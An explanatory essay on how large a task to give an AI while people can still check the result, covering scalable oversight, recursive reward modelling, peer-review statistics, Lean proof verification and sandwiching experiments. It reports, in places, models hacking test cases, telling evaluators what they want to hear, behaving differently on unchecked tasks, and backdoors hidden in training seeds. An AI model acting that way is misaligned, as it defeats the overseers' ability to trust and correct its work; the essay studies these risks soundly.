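# How large a task to give an AI when people must be able to check the result

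## What does the rule say, and where does it come from?

Research on supervising AI suggests a rule for how much work an AI system should do before a person checks the result. The rule is to give the AI the largest piece of work that a person, alone or with help from another AI, can still judge reliably. A piece, or subtask, is a part of a larger job that someone hands over, gets back and judges as one unit. The rule applies to everyday use, where an engineer accepts or rejects the work of an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to take many steps on its own, such as writing and running code). It also applies to training, where developers teach many models by having people rate their outputs.

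Suppose a research group wants an agent to reproduce a published machine-learning experiment, which would take a skilled person about 40 hours. The work includes finding and cleaning the data, writing the training code, running it, scoring the trained model and comparing the score with the published one. The group could have a reviewer approve each line of code before the agent writes the next. It could assign parts of a few hours each, one at a time, such as preparing the data or writing the scoring script. Or it could assign the whole job and wait for a finished codebase and a short report.

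If the reviewer assigns the work one line at a time, she can follow everything but saves little time. If she assigns the whole job, she saves most of a working week, but the result can be wrong without looking wrong. For example, if some test examples have slipped into the training data, that mistake may bring the agent's score close to the published one. A part that takes a few hours is easier to check. She can open the data script, count how many examples appear in both the training and test sets, and accept the script or send it back.

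The reason to prefer large pieces is that they save people time. For each piece, someone has to write the instructions, recall the context and fit the returned work to the rest, which takes about as long for a small piece as for a large one. If this takes a quarter of an hour (an invented figure), forty one-hour pieces require ten hours of it and ten four-hour pieces require two and a half, not counting the time spent judging the results.

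The reason to stop enlarging them is the reviewer. Call the share of serious errors that are present in a piece of work and that she fails to notice her miss rate. Her evaluation limit is the largest piece she can judge reliably, with the time and help she has. In symbols, let m(s) be her miss rate on pieces of size s, with size in hours of skilled human work, and let ε be the highest miss rate the job can tolerate. The limit s* is the largest s for which m(s) ≤ ε, and the rule is to hand over pieces of size s*. (This treats size as the only thing that makes work hard to judge, which is a simplification.)

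The miss rate matters more here than overall accuracy, because accepting flawed work does more harm than rejecting sound work. After a rejection the agent tries again, but a flaw the reviewer accepts goes into everything that comes after it.

The definition of s* does not include the agent's own ability. An agent that could do all 40 hours of work without error would still have to work in parts if the reviewer could not tell a flawless reproduction from a flawed one. The people who developed the idea recognized this as a real loss.

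### Why the limit matters in training

The idea comes from work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. People compare several outputs for the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Reinforcement learning then repeatedly adjusts the original model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. People rate only a sample of the outputs, and the reward model scores the rest. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, this way. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), a post by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, people preferred InstructGPT to a pretrained model 100 times larger, and the training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback.

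The same three wrote that RLHF is fundamentally limited because it assumes that people can accurately evaluate what the AI does. They thought people were pretty good at this in 2022, but expected trouble with harder tasks, such as finding all the flaws in a large codebase or a scientific paper. A model might then learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear.

This can happen without any bad intent in the model. If a reproduction with leaked test data earns the same rating as a sound one, training rewards both equally, and the model tends to learn whichever is easier to produce. Automatic checks have the same weakness. Leike's later post *Alignment is not solved* lists Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an early model, trained with heavy reinforcement learning, that had a strong tendency to hack test cases, that is, to make the tests pass without solving the problem.

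*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) also argues that optimisation removes the mistakes reviewers catch, so those that remain are concentrated among the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. A reviewer who finds nine in ten of a junior colleague's bugs therefore can't assume that she will find nine in ten of a trained agent's. The largest task whose result she can check may be much smaller for the agent than for the colleague.

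Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a workshop talk, put the problem as a picture with two lines. One shows the difficulty of the tasks that AI can tackle, which rises with AI progress. The other shows the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate, and this one, he said, "doesn't scale with AI progress". He expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the first line passes the second. In terms of the reproduction: a reviewer who can judge three-hour pieces of code can supervise everything an agent does, as long as the agent can only manage one-hour jobs. Once it can manage 40-hour jobs, she has to cut the work into a dozen or more pieces or find a way to judge more at once. (The level human line is a premise of the talk. Whether people's limit really stays put is an empirical question.)

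Methods that let people judge more at once are called scalable oversight. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a July 2023 podcast interview with Filan, Leike defined it as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks. The help may be a critique, a summary, or a counter-argument from a second model. For example, if a model points to a suspect line of code and gives an input that makes the program fail, the reviewer has much less to do than if she had to search the codebase herself. These techniques depend on the claim that work is easier to evaluate than to produce, which Leike thinks is true in many fields, with exceptions.

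### Recursive reward modelling, step by step

Recursive reward modelling is the form of scalable oversight that matters most for the history of the rule. Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed it in 2018, and he brought the idea with him to OpenAI in 2021. The method, which Leike explains by levels, trains AI assistants on evaluation tasks that people can judge, then uses those assistants to help people judge harder tasks.

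Level one is plain RLHF, on tasks that people can evaluate reliably without help. Finding a bug in a short script can be such a task if the assistant also supplies an example that the reviewer can run to see whether the script fails. The reviewer rewards reports of real bugs and penalizes false alarms, and after enough training the group has an assistant that finds bugs well.

At level two, the level-one assistant helps her judge work she could not judge alone, perhaps the agent's entire codebase for the reproduction. Her verdicts then train the agent that writes the codebase. The same procedure can produce a stronger assistant, whose work she can evaluate only with the level-one assistant's help. That stronger assistant can help her judge work at level three, and the process can repeat at higher levels.

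A single job can also involve several levels. To prove that a bug is real, an assistant may have to write a complicated test case. The test case can have bugs of its own, so the reviewer may need help checking it too. Leike's condition was that the chain of dependencies must not form a loop, in which two pieces of work each rely on the other for approval.

A bug report that the reviewer has confirmed is good evidence of a bug, but an assistant reporting no bugs is much weaker evidence that the code is sound. According to the talk, the reviewer can verify each problem the assistant raises and still not learn of all the problems. This changes the standard that work has to meet. Alignment research (research on making AI systems act as people intend) passes at level two if it has no flaws that people could confirm once someone pointed them out. At level three, it passes if no research that itself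 survives such scrutiny refutes it.

Leike kept returning to the difficulty of knowing when to trust the assistant. Trainers may not know which level a task belongs to. A model may learn to tell the levels apart better than they can, and then behave well on the kinds of tasks that people check and differently on the others. He said he did not know how to determine a task's level in general. He guessed that human institutions also get worse at evaluation as the level rises, and gave economic policy as an example. He agreed with a questioner that level two alone would already get people very far.

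A good assistant would raise s* for the reviewer of the reproduction without changing the rule. She might then accept the data preparation and the training loop as one piece, where before she needed to see them separately.

### Who first stated the rule?

The parts of the rule appear in several texts from 2022 and 2023 about a plan to have AI systems do alignment research, though nobody stated it in those words. Leike set out the plan in March 2022 in a post called "A minimal viable product for alignment". People would build a system good enough to help them make faster progress on the alignment problem, instead of solving it once and for all. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* still calls such a system an "alignment MVP", after Leike.

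The part of the rule about handing over as much as possible is in OpenAI's August 2022 post. Human researchers would shift more and more of their effort from doing research to reviewing research done by AI systems, until they could "off-load almost all of the cognitive labor". Leike states the limit most clearly in his December 2022 post, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wrote that people have to mistrust what the model does anyway, and discard it if they can't rigorously evaluate it.

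He applied this to an uncomfortable case in which a model writes code that depends on a certain number being prime. The model has a reliable hunch that the number is prime but can offer no evidence. The reviewer's assistant points out the gap, and the reviewer rejects the code. She does so even if the hunch was right and the code would have worked, because she can't tell an honest hunch from a planted bug. Unless people find another way to supervise such tasks, they have to do them by hand. Researchers call this kind of loss, in which people give up capability for safety, an alignment tax.

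Neither post covers the size of each piece, but in the Filan interview Leike leaned towards small ones. He wanted to automate 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks in alignment research, which by his reckoning could multiply output up to a thousandfold. (Spread evenly over a 40-hour job, 99 per cent automation would leave people 24 minutes of work, and 99.9 per cent would leave about two and a half.) But the tasks he had in mind were modest and well scoped, such as suggesting next steps for a paper, writing the code for particular experiments, or interpreting the results. A general recipe would then combine many such tasks into larger work.

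Leike's reason was partly safety. A system that only has to do well over its next few thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models write in) has no need to pursue goals of its own over months. Filan was not quite convinced, because deciding what to do next seems to require a view of the whole project. Leike answered that the prompt could include the wider context, and a person could then judge whether the proposed direction looks better than what she would have thought of, without waiting years to see how it turns out.

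Leike conceded that a system trained end to end on final results might turn out more capable than one trained on small steps. He accepted this because an automated alignment researcher does not have to win customers. A company that sells coding agents does, and its customers pay for every hour they spend reviewing. Small pieces add to that expense, so customers naturally want the largest pieces they can still check. The wording "as large as possible while still checkable" comes from no single author. It combines Leike's refusal to accept what nobody can evaluate with a concern for reviewers' time that leads to larger pieces than he favored.

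Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) come close to this rule in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, which sketches a way to train a highly capable model to break complex tasks into subtasks "still amenable to human-level guidance". They also make explicit an assumption that any such scheme needs, which they call the part-to-complete generalization hypothesis: if the solutions to the subtasks are aligned with what people want, the complete solution will be too.

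Approving twelve parts of the reproduction does not amount to approving the whole. The data script may scale the images one way while the scoring script expects another, even though each script is correct on its own. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a similar failure in safety research, where people could combine correct results into an assessment that is more confident than the results justify. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike had warned against relying on generalisation at all where evaluation was possible, arguing that people who stop evaluating cannot notice when the generalisation stops working. On that view, combining the parts is a further piece of work that someone has to evaluate.

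### Two versions from 2026

By 2026 much the same rule had appeared outside the small group that worked on RLHF. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), discusses networks of AI agents and people who pass tasks to one another. It proposes contract-first decomposition, where decomposition means splitting a task into pieces whose results are later combined. An agent or person may delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the output would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system keeps splitting the task until the pieces match the available checks, such as formal proofs or automated unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one).

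Verifiability decides when the splitting stops. The procedure starts from the whole task and stops as soon as a piece passes, so it should leave pieces about as large as the checks allow, although size is never an explicit goal. It would reject the reproduction as a single task, because no unit test can establish that a reproduction is correct. It would split off the data preparation and perhaps stop there, since a short program can count the overlap between training and test data.

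The paragraph explaining why the agent's score differs from the published one is harder to check, and splitting it into sentences does not make it easier. The procedure depends on smaller pieces being easier to verify. For subjective work, the framework relies instead on people specifying what they want and giving feedback over several rounds. Tomašev and colleagues propose the splitting rule but report no trial of it.

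Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, reviewed research on how waste heat from buildings, traffic and industry warms cities. They used language models to screen papers and extract findings from more than 500 of them. In their supporting material, they set two conditions for giving a task to AI. The AI must be capable of the task, and the researchers must understand the task well enough to judge both the output and how the AI produced it. They mainly emphasized the second condition.

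Screening met both conditions. The AI decided from title and abstract whether a paper belonged in the review, using criteria that any of the reviewers could apply. Checking every decision would have used up the time the AI saved, so the reviewers checked a sample of 90 papers that the AI had rejected with high confidence, and found none that belonged. They estimated from this that at most about 4 per cent of the rejections in that group were wrong. If 4 per cent had been wrong, a sample of 90 would contain no errors only about one time in forty. The reviewers did check the extracted findings by hand, and 627 of the 959 sign-off decisions were to modify or reject.

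The team delegated at least one task before it knew how to judge the results. It asked the AI to find papers with evidence of feedback, the process in which a warmer city runs more air conditioning and so gives off more heat, and to describe the mechanism. The AI found many, and the researchers realised that they had no clear basis for saying which ones counted. They checked a small subset by hand and found that the AI had applied the label too broadly. They then narrowed the question to papers that reported a feedback parameter, or gave enough information to derive one, and ran the AI on the affected papers again, which led them to reclassify three. The AI was still answering one question about one paper at a time, so the task was no smaller, but the reviewers could now tell whether an answer was right.

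## What makes a piece of work checkable, apart from its length?

Hours of work and lines of code are poor guides to how hard a result is to check. In August 2026, Claude, a model made by Anthropic, finished a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and people can be confident that it is correct after reading very few of those lines. Experts still disagree about whether some one-paragraph pieces of work are right, even after reading every word.

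### A proof that nobody has to read

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer asked a question that exposed a gap, and Wiles spent a year closing it. The proof he published in 1995 runs to 129 pages and took months to verify.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, Claude took 11 days to write a proof of the theorem in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which every logical step has to be explicit. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks the steps. The proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, and contains 29,511 theorems, according to a companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. People occasionally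 suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

The team then recompiled every theorem from source and built the whole proof as a single project. They set the build to fail if any step was missing or if the proof assumed anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool, the comparator, confirmed that the proof establishes exactly the statement in a reference file, and a second, independently written kernel also accepted the proof. These checks need computer time (a clean build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores) but very little human attention.

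People still have to check what the statement means. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem says, and the kernel checks only the first. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives examples of how the second can go wrong. Someone can name a statement "TheRiemannHypothesis" when it is not the Riemann hypothesis, or redefine the natural numbers so that a line looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this check is quick because Mathlib already contains a statement of the theorem that its maintainers have examined, and Anthropic's build derives that statement from Claude's. For a theorem that Mathlib does not state, a Lean expert has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the theorem.

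Someone also has to look at the list of axioms. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short bogus proof that Lean marked as correct because of a bug, since fixed. An extra axiom in the list revealed that the proof was bogus.

The same 13 million lines would be much harder to judge if Mathlib's maintainers wanted to know whether to add them to the library. By Claude's own later assessment, about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and the files have no comments. Several famous theorems appear only in the restricted versions that this proof needs. None of this affects whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but a maintainer would have to consider all of it, and a kernel can't make that judgment.

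*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* raises a question about experiments on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give some flaw in order to study it. The question is how relevant the result of such an experiment is to whether the next generation of AI agents will be scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The answer might take one paragraph. A reviewer can check every fact in it and still have no way to check whether the author gives the experiment the right weight, and other experts may weigh it differently. If the weight is wrong, any safety assessment that relies on the experiment may be wrong too.

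### Is work easier to judge than to produce?

*Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* is Leike's fullest defence of the claim that evaluation is easier than generation. His first case is mathematical. Suppose a formula has 100 variables, each either true or false. Finding values that make the formula true may mean searching through up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but anyone who has the right values can substitute them and see that they work. Problems whose solutions can be checked quickly in this way make up the class NP, and most computer scientists believe that many of them cannot be solved quickly.

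His other examples are less formal. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. A company spends far less effort judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it. Leike argued that if those judgements were worthless, promotions and firings would be essentially random, and companies that didn't evaluate their employees would do better than those that did.

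The NP case covers only part of what a reviewer needs. A set of values that satisfies a formula proves that the formula has a solution, but in general nobody knows of equally short evidence that a formula has none. Code reviewers have the same problem when they try to rule out bugs.

In the informal cases, people can see much of the evidence for themselves. Football has a scoreboard, and the owner of a phone soon learns how long the battery lasts. By contrast, Leike noted that people who buy nutritional supplements can't measure the active ingredients without laboratory equipment, so low-quality products often flood the market.

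He also listed exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. Anyone can put a picture of a dog through a hash function, which turns a file into a short string of characters, but a person who sees only the string can hardly tell that it came from a picture of a dog.

Work is even harder to evaluate when its author wants to deceive. Someone can plant a backdoor in a model (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. In the reproduction of the machine-learning experiment, a reviewer who had never heard of this attack would read the line that sets the random seed without suspecting it.

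Leike left open how much easier evaluation is than generation when the reviewer can't run the code. If the code might attack the computer it runs on, she has to read it first. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. Leike thought that in such a case, rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it, which would make evaluation harder than generation.

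### What 77 per cent agreement means

Leike gave numbers for one case, peer review. He estimated that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet when NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its 2021 submissions to two independent committees, they made the same accept-or-reject decision on 77 per cent of the papers. Leike called this an incredibly high rate of agreement.

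Much of it would happen by chance. Suppose that each committee accepts a quarter of the papers at random. They will both accept one paper in sixteen and both reject nine in sixteen, so they will agree on 62.5 per cent without reading anything. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far the committees get from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

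With 77 per cent observed and 62.5 per cent by chance, κ is about 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The actual acceptance rate was a little lower. NeurIPS (2021) reported that, of the 882 papers in the experiment, one committee accepted 206 and the other 195, an average of 22.7 per cent, and that they disagreed on 203. The overall acceptance rate at NeurIPS was 25.6 per cent. The rest of the table can be calculated from the committ
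ees' totals and the number of disagreements.

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejects | 96 | 580 |

With these counts, chance agreement is 64.9 per cent and κ is about 0.34. The raw figure of 77 per cent is even less informative than that suggests. If the second committee had rejected every paper unread, it would have agreed with the first on 676 of the 882 papers (76.6 per cent), only three fewer than the 679 it agreed on after reviewing them.

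The second committee accepted 48 per cent of the papers the first had accepted and 14 per cent of those it had rejected. The reviewers therefore learned something about the papers with about a hundredth of the effort, which supports Leike's general point. But their judgments were a weak basis for deciding what to accept, since the other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* gives similar figures for the conference's first such test, in 2014, when a second committee confirmed roughly half of the acceptances and five in six of the rejections. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary.

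Leike compared the committees' 77 per cent agreement favourably with that of OpenAI's raters of model outputs, who agreed with one another 70 to 80 per cent of the time. If those raters were choosing the better of two outputs, they would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, and their κ would be between 0.4 and 0.6, higher than the committees'. Leike also cited 94 per cent agreement on accepting the papers with the top ratings. CSPaper's *NeurIPS2021 Experiment*, a secondary account, is hard to reconcile with that figure. It reports that more than half of the papers one committee chose as spotlights, one of the top categories, were rejected by the other. The 94 per cent may include all the papers that neither committee considered for a top rating.

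The experiment supports the claim that reviewers can partly predict one another's verdicts on work by authors who are mostly trying to do good research. None of these numbers measures how often reviewers miss errors, because two committees can agree and both be wrong, and nobody has a list of which papers deserved to get in. A low κ doesn't show that committees overlook errors either, since they can disagree about whether a sound paper is interesting.

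### Work that someone has optimised for approval

That last condition was at the centre of a dispute in 2022, when Leike shared his plan for automating alignment research on an online forum. A critic objected that if people select the research that looks promising to reviewers, they also select for research that fools reviewers. The critic was appealing to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. (Later experiments found that training can teach models to mislead the people who judge them.)

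Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, replied that the size of this problem depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, recognising good work is far easier than producing it, even without a formal statement to check against. In other fields everything depends on complicated judgements, and a clever search for arguments helps little. He placed alignment research somewhere in the middle, with large differences between its branches.

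The critic also argued that, of all the ten-page documents that would convince a reviewer, only a tiny fraction contain a proposal that works, because being correct is a demanding extra condition. The reply was that this argument proves too much, since it applies equally to documents written by people. On this view, a reviewer is easier to fool when she has little time, but with a long review and well-informed critics, doing good work soon becomes easier than fooling her.

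In a related argument for optimism, Leike said that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, so research by people alone would be in trouble too. Others in the discussion replied that people's proposals contain honest mistakes but have not been selected from an enormous number of candidates for looking right, as an AI's might be.

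Leike thought it unlikely that people could tell all the good proposals from the bad ones unaided, and hoped AI assistance would help reviewers do it. He also thought it much more important to avoid accepting bad proposals than to catch every good one.

An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose an agent submits 100 attempts, of which 10 are sound, and the reviewer accepts all 10 but also accepts a tenth of the flawed ones, which is 9. If she accepted only half of the sound attempts and still missed a tenth of the flawed ones, the agent could double its output and she would again accept 10 sound attempts, but with 18 flawed ones. More attempts can make up for good work she rejects, but they don't make an accepted piece more likely to be sound. That likelihood depends on how often the agent gets things right as well as on how often she misses flaws.

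### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Christiano's distinction between fields has a counterpart for single tasks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* follows Leike in placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria that let people verify success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether the output is good.

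Fuzzy tasks are not always hard to judge. Few people could write down exactly what makes something a bus, but almost anyone can look at a photograph and say whether there is a bus in it. The tasks that worry the paper's authors are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, for which criteria are missing and human judgement is also systematically flawed. The word "systematically" matters here. If reviewers make scattered mistakes, a group of them can outvote the errors. If they share a bias, adding reviewers only makes the group more confident. (Errors that are correlated in this way also cause trouble when people combine many pieces of work.)

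Tasks that look crisp can contain many fuzzy decisions. An agent that searches another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the tests and how to interpret the results. The reproduction also mixes crisp work with fuzzy decisions. Counting the examples that appear in both the training and test data is crisp once someone has decided what counts as the same example. Two photographs of one street, taken a second apart, might or might not count as the same. The agent could decide this in one line of code, and the reviewer could read that line without noticing the choice.

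People can sometimes make a fuzzy task crisp by asking a narrower question, as Li and colleagues did in their review of urban heat. But the narrower question may leave out something they wanted to know. Splitting a fuzzy task into parts helps if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole. How often that is true in alignment research is an open question.

Joe Carlsmith makes a similar division between kinds of research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, and sorts them by how people evaluate the results:

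- In "number-go-up" research, the main question is whether some precise measurement improved, such as a language model's error in predicting internet text.
- In normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret it and what it predicts. These questions are fuzzier, but Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of answering them, because experiments and formal methods such as mathematics keep correcting their ideas.
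- In conceptual research, people can neither test the work nor check it formally by the time they have to judge it, so they think about it and argue. His examples include philosophy and futurism, where disagreements persist much longer.

The originality of a piece of work doesn't affect whether Carlsmith counts it as conceptual research. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. A forecast of the distant future does count, because its outcome will be known too late to help the person judging the forecast.

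A precise score is useful for checking only if it measures the right thing. In the reproduction, leaked test data can push the agent's score towards the published figure, however precise that score is. A reviewer who relies on the score alone is like someone who accepts a Lean proof without reading the statement it proves. Lean confirms that the proof is valid, but the statement may not be the one that was intended.

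Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual research. He is fairly optimistic about experimental research, which he thinks could then help people learn to evaluate the rest. He says nobody yet knows whether conceptual work will be harder to automate in practice, but he wrote in 2025 that AI systems already seemed decent at philosophy.

### Judging the work and judging where it came from

In most of these examples, the reviewer looks only at the finished work. Carlsmith calls this output-focused evaluation and contrasts it with process-focused evaluation, which looks at how the work was produced. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can try to follow the physics. She can also look into the professors who wrote it and find out whether other physicists reviewed it.

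People usually mix the two without noticing. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi because the story is detailed and consistent. The detail and consistency are facts about the story, but they count in Bob's favour only because he probably couldn't have invented such a good one. If Bob were far more intelligent than the detective, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

Code review works the same way. A manager's checks on an employee's script may catch accidental bugs but miss any he hid on purpose. Her checks are enough if she has good reason to think he hid none. She needs stronger checks for an identical script from someone she knows nothing about. The Lean Language Reference likewise recommends light checks for honest attempts at a proof and heavier ones for attempts that may be malicious, and it puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the second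 group.

This weakens the argument that researchers can judge an AI's papers as well as they already judge one another's. They usually know that a colleague was trying to get a paper right, but they have less evidence of that for an AI system. The critic in the 2022 dispute made much the same point. A person who writes an alignment proposal knows how she arrived at it and can explain her reasoning, while an AI system might give plausible reasoning that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

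Process-focused evidence about AI systems has to come from other sources. Researchers can train a model on problems they can check, test it on harder problems they can also check, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems they can't check. They can also try to infer a model's aims from its internal workings. A model that deliberately manipulated the evidence could defeat the first method, and perhaps the second.

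### Results that are unsafe to try

If people can't tell whether work is good from the work itself or its source, they can often use it and see what happens. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin, of the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses when they can't. For example, a company could test a new drug directly by giving it to patients, but this may kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may reveal little about how well it works in patients. Griffin observes that people in many fields face this trade-off between directness and safety.

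There is a reasonable range of tests for research that makes AI more capable. It is hard to judge a research idea in advance, but it eventually either improves scores on standard tests or doesn't. Even a document about company culture, which is very hard to evaluate directly, may eventually affect profits. Such feedback can be slow and sparse, but companies can survive getting it.

The direct test of alignment research on very powerful systems would be to deploy the system and see whether it causes a catastrophe. The safe tests are indirect, and some are suspect, such as asking whether the research looks good to human evaluators. Griffin leaves open whether researchers can find tests that are both fairly safe and fairly direct, and thinks the prospects for automating alignment research depend heavily on the answer.

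The lack of safe tests removes a protection that other sciences have. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed in it, but the mistake did little harm because Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to give it up. A field that can keep testing its ideas can tolerate reviewers who are often mistaken, but reviewers have to be right beforehand if the first serious mistake might leave no chance to correct it.

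The reproduction is one of the safer tasks to give an AI because the group can test the result directly. They can run the agent's code on an isolated computer, repeat the training with a different random seed, and try the model on data the agent has never seen. If the score drops sharply on the new data, the reviewer has good evidence of a leak that she might never have found by reading the code.

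### The properties that set the limit

The evaluation limit s* was defined by a miss rate m(s) that depends only on size. It is more accurate to write m(s, x), where x stands for everything else about the work and the situation. For a Lean proof of a statement that people have already checked, m hardly grows with s, and the practical limit is computing time. For a judgement about what an experiment implies, m may be above the tolerable rate ε at every size. Then there is no s*, and the reviewer needs better evidence or a different question before any piece is small enough. The main things that x has to include are:

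- whether some criterion settles the question, and whether it matches what people actually want to know;
- how much of the work a person must read to apply that criterion;
- whether the claim is that something exists, such as a bug, or that nothing of the kind exists anywhere;
- whether reviewers' mistakes are scattered or shared;
- what the reviewer knows about how the author works and what the author was aiming for;
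- whether anyone can safely try the result, and how soon they would learn the answer.

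## How is the difficulty of evaluation measured?

To find her evaluation limit, a reviewer has to know how her miss rate changes as the pieces of work get larger. She can only learn that from work for which someone has independently established the correct verdict, which researchers call the ground truth. Establishing it takes a lot of effort, so people often record something easier to measure, such as how long she took or whether a colleague agreed with her.

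Accuracy, agreement between reviewers, review time and miss rate can give very different impressions of the same reviews. Suppose two reviewers each accept all 100 data-preparation scripts after a glance, and 10 of the scripts leak test examples into the training data. The reviewers are 90 per cent accurate, agree on every verdict and spend less than a minute per script, but their miss rate is 100 per cent because they catch none of the 10 faulty scripts.

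### Accuracy, and how to test people on work beyond them

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth. It depends heavily on the mix of sound and flawed work. If half of the scripts had leaked, the same two reviewers would have scored 50 per cent. An accuracy figure means little unless you also know what someone would score by accepting everything. Accuracy also treats rejecting a sound script and accepting a flawed one as equally bad.

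Measuring accuracy is even harder when the work is too difficult for the reviewer, because somebody has to know the right verdicts. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that experts can settle but the participants can't, and a model whose ability lies between the two groups'. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge how well they did. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. They would be in the same position as everyone else if AI systems come to know more than the best experts, except that someone could tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

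Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested a simplified version at Anthropic. They used answer keys in place of experts, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. The four-choice questions came from two existing sets. MMLU is mostly practice exam questions, many of which need specialised knowledge. QuALITY's questions are about short stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they had to use the model to find the relevant passages.

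The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, trained with RLHF. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each question set. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. They could ask the model anything and could restart the conversation if they suspected that one of its confident statements was false. After each question they saw the correct answer.

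In each group, one person did far better unaided than the other four (84 per cent on MMLU and 89 per cent on QuALITY) and also beat the model. The researchers left both out of the results, since neither lacked the skills that the model was supposed to supply. The accuracy of the rest, in per cent, was:

| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
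| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model's best result on both MMLU and QuALITY. The model's help closed 55 per cent of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and 63 per cent on QuALITY. These shares are rough, because the expert figure for MMLU is a guess at what a committee of experts would score.

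The participants worked out their own methods. On MMLU, they asked the model for specific facts and definitions before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer from the model wouldn't influence them. They also asked about each choice as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether the model contradicted itself. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then searched the story for that quotation.

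Bowman and colleagues called this a proof of concept and did not think the method would be good enough for more capable systems, partly because participants saw the right answers as they went along. In real oversight nobody reveals the answers, so people have to work out when their method is reliable enough to use.

The participants may also not have been evaluating the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that on MMLU, people who had more than one exchange with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly. They suggested that part of the gain could come from people answering the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise going with the model.

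The MMLU figures fit that strategy well. Suppose a person knows 43 per cent of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. Alone, she scores 57 per cent. If she instead gives the model's answer whenever she doesn't know, and the model is right on 57 per cent of those questions, as it is overall, she scores 76 per cent, almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues observed. The model probably did worse on questions that people found hard, so the match may be partly luck. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72 per cent, about five points below the real result. People may have gained the extra points by looking up the model's quotations.

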